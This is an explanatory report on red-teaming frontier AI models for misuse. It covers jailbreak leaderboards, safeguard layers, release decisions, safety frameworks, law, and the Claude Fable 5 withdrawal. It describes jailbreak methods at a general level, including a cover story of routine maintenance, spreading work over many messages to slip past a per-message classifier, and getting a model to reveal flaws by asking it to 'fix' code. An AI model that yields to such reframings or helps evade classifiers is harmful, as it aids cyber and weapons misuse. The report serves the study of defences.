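Making a model more capable can help attackers. If the model understands an obscure language or code that the weaker classifier checking it doesn't, an attacker can use it to get past the classifier. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to upgrade the classifier too.

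### The same attacks on four models

Timings from separate tests are hard to compare because the attackers and their access differ. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI avoided this problem in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by running the same 1,500 attacks on several companies' models in the summer of 2026.

The researchers started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 complete attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

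Trying every attack on every request would have been very expensive, so they narrowed the attacks down in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per area and kept it for an area if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests from that area, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75 percent counted as a universal jailbreak.

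| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. But areas that were weak against random attacks also tended to be weak against the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two vulnerable models.

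Newer models weren't always safer. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did no better or did worse.

The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. For cyber misuse on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, which is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. In the technical report, Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably, which is $206 for an attacker who screens out weak attacks first and $954 for one who tests every attack fully. Estimates for the same model and area therefore differ by up to 40-fold depending on the method. They also depend on what a company charges for access, so a discount would make its model look easier to break.

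The announcement overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The technical report defines a jailbreak as an attack that works in at least one area, and no attack on that model met the standard for biology.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound, and it would have been about ten times higher if the researchers had tried ten times as many attacks and still found nothing. It also can't be used to tell which of the two models is better defended.

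The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because the automated judge missed many successes. People who checked 600 answers found that it had missed 24 percent of the real successes overall and 33 percent in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent on average, below the 75 percent it needs to count as universal. This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, given the ten on Grok 4.3, but it makes the biology result less reassuring.

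FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but it used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers because running them on this scale would have cost too much. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. It also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, yet UK AISI had broken a version of that model in six hours, before OpenAI made its last changes to the safeguards. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

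A zero on the leaderboard therefore means that someone who tries only publicly known tricks and gives up quickly will probably fail. Many would-be attackers fit this description, so the result is useful, but it is little evidence of whether a skilled team would fail.

FAR.AI benefits if people think that safeguards need more testing. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it describes red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-5 and raising over $30 million for its work. It also suggests that governments could require FAR.AI's own minimum standard when they buy AI systems. None of this gives it an obvious reason to favour one company in the ranking.

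### Newer scores from two companies that sell testing

Models have changed since July. Gray Swan tests new releases with jailbreaks of one or more messages and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its November 2026 results for three new models were:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

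At these rates, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average to get one harmful biology answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 16 from Gemini 4 Neon, assuming every attempt is equally likely to succeed. A determined person could make that many attempts. But one harmful answer is a much smaller breach, so these figures don't contradict the hours that experts needed to find a universal jailbreak.

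Google's model is only about twice as easy to break as OpenAI's on this biology test, while FAR.AI found a far larger gap between the companies' earlier models. Google may have improved its safeguards, but we can't tell from the scores because the two tests use different attacks and define success differently. All three models also did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, but the two sets of requests may not be equally difficult, so the biology safeguards aren't necessarily weaker.

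Results from Gray Swan's contest that month ranged more widely. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. They broke the most resistant one, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3 percent of attempts, or about one message in 330. They broke the weakest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4 percent.

Gray Swan has a direct commercial interest, because the AI developers it ranks are also potential customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It names each model when it publishes results, which at least makes favouritism easier to spot.

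Scale AI also sells red-teaming to AI developers, other businesses and governments. Oathout and colleagues ran their 1,849 cyber prompts on six models. The worst one, which anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 44 percent of the prompts. The leading closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, each did so for under 16 percent.

The 44 percent is the result for one model, not an average for downloadable models. Scale also sent each request as a single message, so its test doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could get. Cisco (2026), which publishes its own leaderboard, found that a model's results on single messages poorly predict its results in longer conversations. The two success rates differed by up to 35 percentage points in one direction, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and up to 55 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro.

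### One weak model is enough

The rise from minutes to hours is good evidence that a company can make a particular kind of misuse much harder by investing in preventing it, but not that misuse in general has become harder, because attackers can choose their model. If Claude Fable 5 refuses to help, they can try Gemini or Grok. Making the best-defended model ten times harder to jailbreak doesn't stop someone who can do the same job with a model that costs $58 to break.

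FAR.AI concludes that AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is slightly overstated, because an attacker also needs a model with enough skill. Someone looking for software flaws gains little from a badly defended model that can't find them. The argument was strong in July because Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagship models. It is weaker when one model is clearly ahead of the others in a dangerous skill, because that model's safeguards then matter most.

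Downloadable models are the hardest to safeguard. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and choose not to run any classifiers. The developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people already have, and there is no account to ban. Scale's 44 percent was measured on an unmodified model, so someone willing to modify it could expect to get more. Similarly, UK AISI took 20 minutes to get past a downloadable model's safeguards, which an attacker could instead remove altogether.

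How much this matters depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Strong safeguards on the leading closed models can therefore delay a dangerous skill from becoming widely available, but they can't prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare. A four-month delay could be very useful to a software company fixing its products, but would hardly be enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

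Developers of downloadable models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by filtering the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well for models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. An attacker with suitable data and enough computing power may be able to restore the missing knowledge.

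## How findings change a release

Experts can eventually get past the safeguards of nearly every model, so a company that waited for a model nobody could jailbreak would probably never release one. A finding therefore rarely determines whether a model is released. People at the company have to work out what went wrong, what to change, and how much of the remaining risk to accept.

### From report to decision

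Suppose a tester playing the extortionists from the earlier example finds a jailbreak two weeks before a launch. When the tester uses it, the model gets from the first computer in a practice network to the customer records in six of ten attempts.

The company first triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Staff repeat the attack, grade its severity and find out which safeguards failed. In this case, the model accepted the task because the tester described it as routine maintenance, and the classifier missed the attack because it checked one message at a time. Different teams may be responsible for the two faults, so one person should be in charge of the whole finding.

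Staff then check the answer against the company's policies. If no policy covers it, Ahmad and colleagues write, the company has to decide whether to create one or change how it wants the model to behave. Authorised security testers also use the methods in the answer to move through networks, so a complete ban would turn away legitimate customers. The company might allow such answers only for users whose identity it has verified. Staff can't always tell from a single answer whether a user has broken a policy, so the company may have to enforce some policies by monitoring accounts.

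To fix the problem, engineers could train the model to refuse such tasks, have the classifier read the whole conversation, or do both. The retest should include the original attack, new variations from someone who hasn't seen the fix, and harmless requests from real network administrators, which the fix shouldn't block. The testers also need the exact version that customers will get.

Some risk usually remains after a fix. Suppose the original attack now always fails, but new variations still work in 3 of 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 78 percent chance of at least one success. If the company bans the account after the tenth attempt, the chance falls to 26 percent. The company therefore can't estimate the remaining risk without knowing how quickly it bans accounts in practice.

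Finally, someone with the authority to postpone the launch has to accept or refuse that risk, sometimes under great time pressure. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards, people could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help create biological weapons. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own. Anthropic released it later that month. A few days is very little time to build and properly test a new safeguard, which is a good reason to look for such problems earlier.

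### What a company can change

Retraining changes the model itself, so the improvement applies wherever people use it. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, although those attacks were prompt injections rather than misuse by the user. But retraining can also change other behaviour, so the company has to repeat tests that the model had already passed.

Adding or tightening a classifier is often quicker than changing the model itself. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 after the Amazon report, and accepted that the stricter classifier would interrupt routine coding more often.

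A company can also restrict what the product does. GPT-4o's tendency to imitate users' voices could have helped fraudsters impersonate people. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI wanted the assistant to use only preset voices, and used the red-teamers' data to develop safeguards and tests that detect any other voice. Copying other voices has legitimate uses, such as speaking for someone who has lost their voice, but the restriction meant OpenAI didn't have to judge who was asking and why.

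A developer can also give the model only to vetted users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the danger to cybersecurity too great (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Selected defenders got access through Project Glasswing. Restricting access suits a model whose skills are themselves dangerous, because a jailbreak matters much less when few users want to do harm. But a criminal could still steal a vetted user's password, and a dishonest employee could misuse their access. The developer also decides who gets the best defensive tools, and may overlook small firms.

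If none of this is enough, the company can delay the release or go ahead and accept the risk. OpenAI accepted some risk with GPT-5.6, which it released even though UK AISI expected further testing to find more universal jailbreaks. That may have been reasonable, but skilled attackers could probably still jailbreak the model when it was released.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

Companies rarely disclose delays caused by weak misuse safeguards, but Amodei disclosed one at Anthropic on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

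Johnson's article conflates this pause on general release, which lasts until the classifiers improve, with a separate training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

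| Decision | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Until they improve |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks, to January |
| Limit use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |

The pause is strong evidence that weak misuse safeguards can hold back a commercial product. It is harder to tell how weak they were, because the passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify a test, a score or an attack that the classifiers must withstand. Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teamer, easily got past the company's cyber safeguards, and this may have contributed to the decision to pause. If Anthropic published the standard, outsiders could check whether the classifiers had met it when releases resume.

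*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Anthropic could also afford a delay better than most companies. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

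### How findings become repeatable tests

A company that fixes a weakness needs to know if a later change brings it back. Programmers call a test for this a regression test. Red-teamers' prompts are a good starting point for these tests because they have already worked at least once.

OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3, released in 2023, is a well-documented early example. Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended red-teaming revealed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. OpenAI turned some of these findings into automated tests:

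1. It took the red-teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them.
2. It gave the prompts to the language model that sits in front of DALL-E 3 and rewrites users' requests before the image generator sees them.
3. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that language model had either refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

The method tests only one layer, so a prompt that passes could still lead to a bad image if the image generator misinterprets harmless words. A company also needs to test the finished images.

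In 2024, OpenAI built a test for GPT-4o that measured whether the model's speech departed from the preset voices. It also reused the red-teamers' recordings of a wide range of voices and accents to check whether the model's abilities and refusals varied with the speaker. Written prompts could not reveal whether a model refused a dangerous request in one accent but answered it in another.

### Why a fix can miss the cause

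Passing a regression test doesn't prove that the company has fixed the underlying problem. In the extortion example, engineers could train the model to refuse anything that resembles the tester's maintenance story. The original attack and hundreds of machine-written variations on it would then fail. But the classifier would still check one message at a time, so an attacker with a different story could spread the same work over many messages and succeed.

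Engineers can look for the cause of a successful attack by changing one part of it at a time. If the attack works with any cover story as long as the messages are short, the story is not the main problem. To test a fix, they can ask a second team to reach the same goal without using the reported method. If that team succeeds quickly, the fix has blocked only the reported example.

Both checks take time, and engineers near a launch are under pressure to close the report. A company could counter this by recording, for each finding, whether the reported attack still works and whether anyone has tested the suspected cause. The people who approve the release would then see which fixes were superficial.

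Regression tests also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that products often change after launch, so a campaign's findings may understate the risks of the updated version or describe problems that no longer exist. The company should rerun the tests after every significant change to the model or its safeguards and occasionally write new ones.

### What company frameworks promise

Many AI companies publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous skills they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

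| Commitment | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous skills | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia had no conditions for halting a release. Naver and xAI set such conditions but didn't promise elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. If a halt depends on a model having dangerous skills, a company can easily avoid it, even by accident, by running tests too weak to detect them.

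Most of the frameworks use misuse testing at two points. Tests of skill show whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company needs strong safeguards, and red-teaming helps the company judge whether they are strong enough. METR quotes the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

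OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework, then in its third version, similarly compared the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed, unlike those in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, so a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's is just as dangerous.

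The weak point is the word "sufficiently." If a red team reports that a universal jailbreak took six hours, OpenAI can't determine from the quoted wording whether that is enough protection. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a board committee oversees the process, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A bad result can therefore stop a release if leadership judges it serious enough.

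METR notes that xAI and Magic relied much more on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold is harder to dispute just before a launch, but a company can meet it by training its model on similar questions. A better rule might combine a threshold with a test the developers haven't seen. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, concluded that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks it reveals.

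Companies can also change their frameworks. The version of Anthropic's that METR examined included conditions for halting both release and development, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. That decision was among the complaints behind a November statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic unsafe. The pause on general release came later that month. Lotz describes it as one of the company's voluntary practices, so Anthropic does not have to do the same next time.

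### The argument for releasing a model that can be jailbroken

Companies that release models with known or likely jailbreaks can reasonably argue that an attacker has to get past several layers of safeguards, that monitoring will catch many who do, that the company can quickly fix the problems it finds, and that defenders benefit from using the model. Each of these claims is true only in some cases.

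Several layers of safeguards protect better when they miss different requests. Suppose criminals send 10,000 malicious requests. Refusal training stops 90 percent, a classifier stops 95 percent of the rest, and monitoring stops half of what remains in time to prevent harm, so 25 requests succeed. But the classifier may have been trained on the same kinds of examples as the model and so miss many of the same requests. If it stops only half of the requests that get past the model, 250 succeed, ten times as many.

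These numbers are invented, but results for GPT-5.5 are mixed. The classifier made up for the model's worst mistakes in biology, but UK AISI's cyber jailbreak got past every layer it was tested against. A company should therefore test the layers together and report how often one catches what another misses.

Monitoring works best against attackers who need many exchanges with the model. A group that spends three weeks breaking into a company's network gives OpenAI or Anthropic many chances to notice. Someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen may already have it before anyone reviews the account. Attackers can also divide their work among several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

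Fast repair helps only after the company learns of the jailbreak. If a criminal group keeps a jailbreak secret for 60 days, cutting the repair time from five days to one shortens the exposure from 65 days to 61. Finding jailbreaks sooner would shorten it far more, which is the best argument for bug bounties and for continued red-teaming after launch. A repair that misses the cause makes the problem worse, because the company believes it has closed a route that is still open.

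Defenders benefit most in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw can often fix it. But they don't necessarily need a general release. Selected organisations got a head start through access to Mythos Preview, which wasn't released to the public. To justify a public release of such a model, a company has to argue that the additional defenders would gain more than the additional attackers. This is plausible when a model finds common flaws that small firms would otherwise miss. It is much less plausible when a model gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens, since most people have no way to use that help for protection.

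The argument is convincing for a moderately capable model with good monitoring and a company that can respond within days. It gets weaker as the damage from a single successful attack grows, because monitoring and repair both let some early attacks through.

### When nobody can recall the weights

Most of the argument assumes that the company keeps control of the model and can therefore change a classifier for all users at once, ban an account, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

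Once a company publishes a model's weights, none of this is possible for downloaded copies. Only the benefit to defenders remains, and it may grow, because a hospital or government office can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to an AI company. A developer therefore has to base the release decision on what the model can do after a malicious user has removed its refusals and trained it further. OpenAI tested for this before publishing gpt-oss.

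A hosted model can end up in the same position if somebody steals its weights. The thief could run it without classifiers or monitoring, and the company could not repair the stolen copy. Protecting the weights therefore also helps prevent misuse, which is a good reason to delay training a more capable model until the company's security improves.

### What the law requires

Few governments require companies to red-team for misuse, and those that do largely leave the details to the companies. As of early December 2026, the main measures differed widely in how much testing they required.

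| Measure | Duty to test for misuse | Duty to report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Documentation and serious incidents, to regulators | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Published summaries, and serious incidents to the state | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Binding from January 2027 |
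| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | None | None | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Monitoring and outside audits, but no specific tests | To a committee of the company's board | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act sets the clearest requirement. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning the most capable ones, have to evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or a passing score. Companies can also sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. METR quotes a measure in the code under which signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

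California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model. The law turns a company's promises about testing into legal duties, but it sets no misuse test of its own. A cautious company that makes detailed promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that makes vague promises. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

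New York's law is similar and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Congress could limit both laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas.

The June executive order concentrates on cybersecurity. The order gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. But the order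 expressly rules out any licence or permit for releasing a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so even a company that takes part may learn nothing about how easily criminals could get past its safeguards.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29 addresses misuse more directly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. President Trump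 called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and release a model in January before the auditor had examined anything.

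Ortutay reports that Amodei wants Congress to require "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or by organisations they license. He also suggests blocking the release of models that reach certain levels of skill without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would need to define a matching improvement. A ban on any model that can be jailbroken would block nearly every release, but a rule that only required the company to test its model would block none. A workable rule would probably set a minimum time for which a model must withstand a skilled team, with specified tools and access, trying to find a universal jailbreak. Regulators would have to raise that minimum as attackers' tools improve.

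## Claude Fable 5: tested, withdrawn and returned

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It lifted the cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic added strict safeguards and offered it to everyone. Three days later both were offline because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and considered it far more serious than Anthropic did.

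| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
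| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier |

### The safeguards and the tests before release

Fable 5 needs strong safeguards because the underlying model is so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. UK AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small, weakly defended company network once it had a way in.

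Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. On a benchmark for writing exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions. They took 27 turns on average to do so, and Fable 5 may have done some useful work before then.

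To test these safeguards, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Several groups then tried to get the model to complete the tasks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
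| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of a longer attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
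| 10a Labs | The same classifiers or very similar ones | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

The automated attacker could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73 percent of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 5 percent on Fable 5, which is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its predecessors.

The 1,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Anthropic's launch announcement cites them in support of Fable 5's classifiers, but the contestants spent them attacking Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* then reported them as hours of testing on Fable 5 itself. The figure is also an estimate, and it averages about 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests that few people made the sustained effort a universal jailbreak usually takes. Contestants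 couldn't heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, although real attackers could do both.

UK AISI's result was the most worrying. Anthropic wanted its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the institute had made real progress in little more than two days. It couldn't yet get Fable 5 to complete long attacks reliably, but it was working on changes that might make this possible. The institute warned that its testing window was short and that the time it took didn't show how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic released the model while this test was still running, so nobody knew whether the safeguards met the company's standard.

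Anthropic did publish these results. It claimed that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that one would be extremely difficult to find, but it said narrower jailbreaks would turn up. The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could go out of date quickly. CNAS (2026) notes that by January 2026, one of Anthropic's earlier defences had survived 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. The next month, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that Trajectory Labs later tried on Fable 5's safeguards.

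### A public claim of a jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic argued that Pliny had got the model to keep responding after it refused, but hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

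The denial is plausible. Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier blocks a request, so a user could easily mistake its answer for Fable 5's. The classifiers Anthropic added for Fable 5 also don't cover psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject isn't evidence that they failed. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the examples.

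Other public jailbreaks did work. The security vendor 0DIN found 11 in its own catalogue that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing, so the real number was probably higher.

### The Amazon report

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has given the fullest public description of what Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic had sent her their report and asked for her opinion.

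Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

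Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* why this could worry officials. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could ask it to fix someone else's software and learn where the flaws are.

Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, describes a small number of minor, already known flaws. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. Even so, Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk, so its description of the behaviour as routine defensive work fits this example less well than it fits most of the report.

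### How the report led to the withdrawal

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, June 11. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

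The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. An official said talks had already gone on for hours that day, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

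The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. When Amodei pointed out that the order would take the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

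CyberScoop names both Amazon and another researcher, probably Pliny, as the source of the government's alarm, while Anthropic names only the Amazon report. The best evidence supports Anthropic's account. Sacks attributed the jailbreak to a trusted partner of both the company and the government, a description that fits Amazon but hardly an anonymous hacker. Fortune and Axios also trace the order to Amazon's calls. Pliny's posts may have added to the alarm, but little suggests they caused the order.

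Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. It isn't clear who started the testing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, disputes this account. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He wouldn't confirm or deny Jassy's role, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The government had less than a day between Jassy's call and the 90-minute deadline, which is very little time to reproduce a jailbreak and find out how far it extends, though it may well have assessed the model's general risks earlier.

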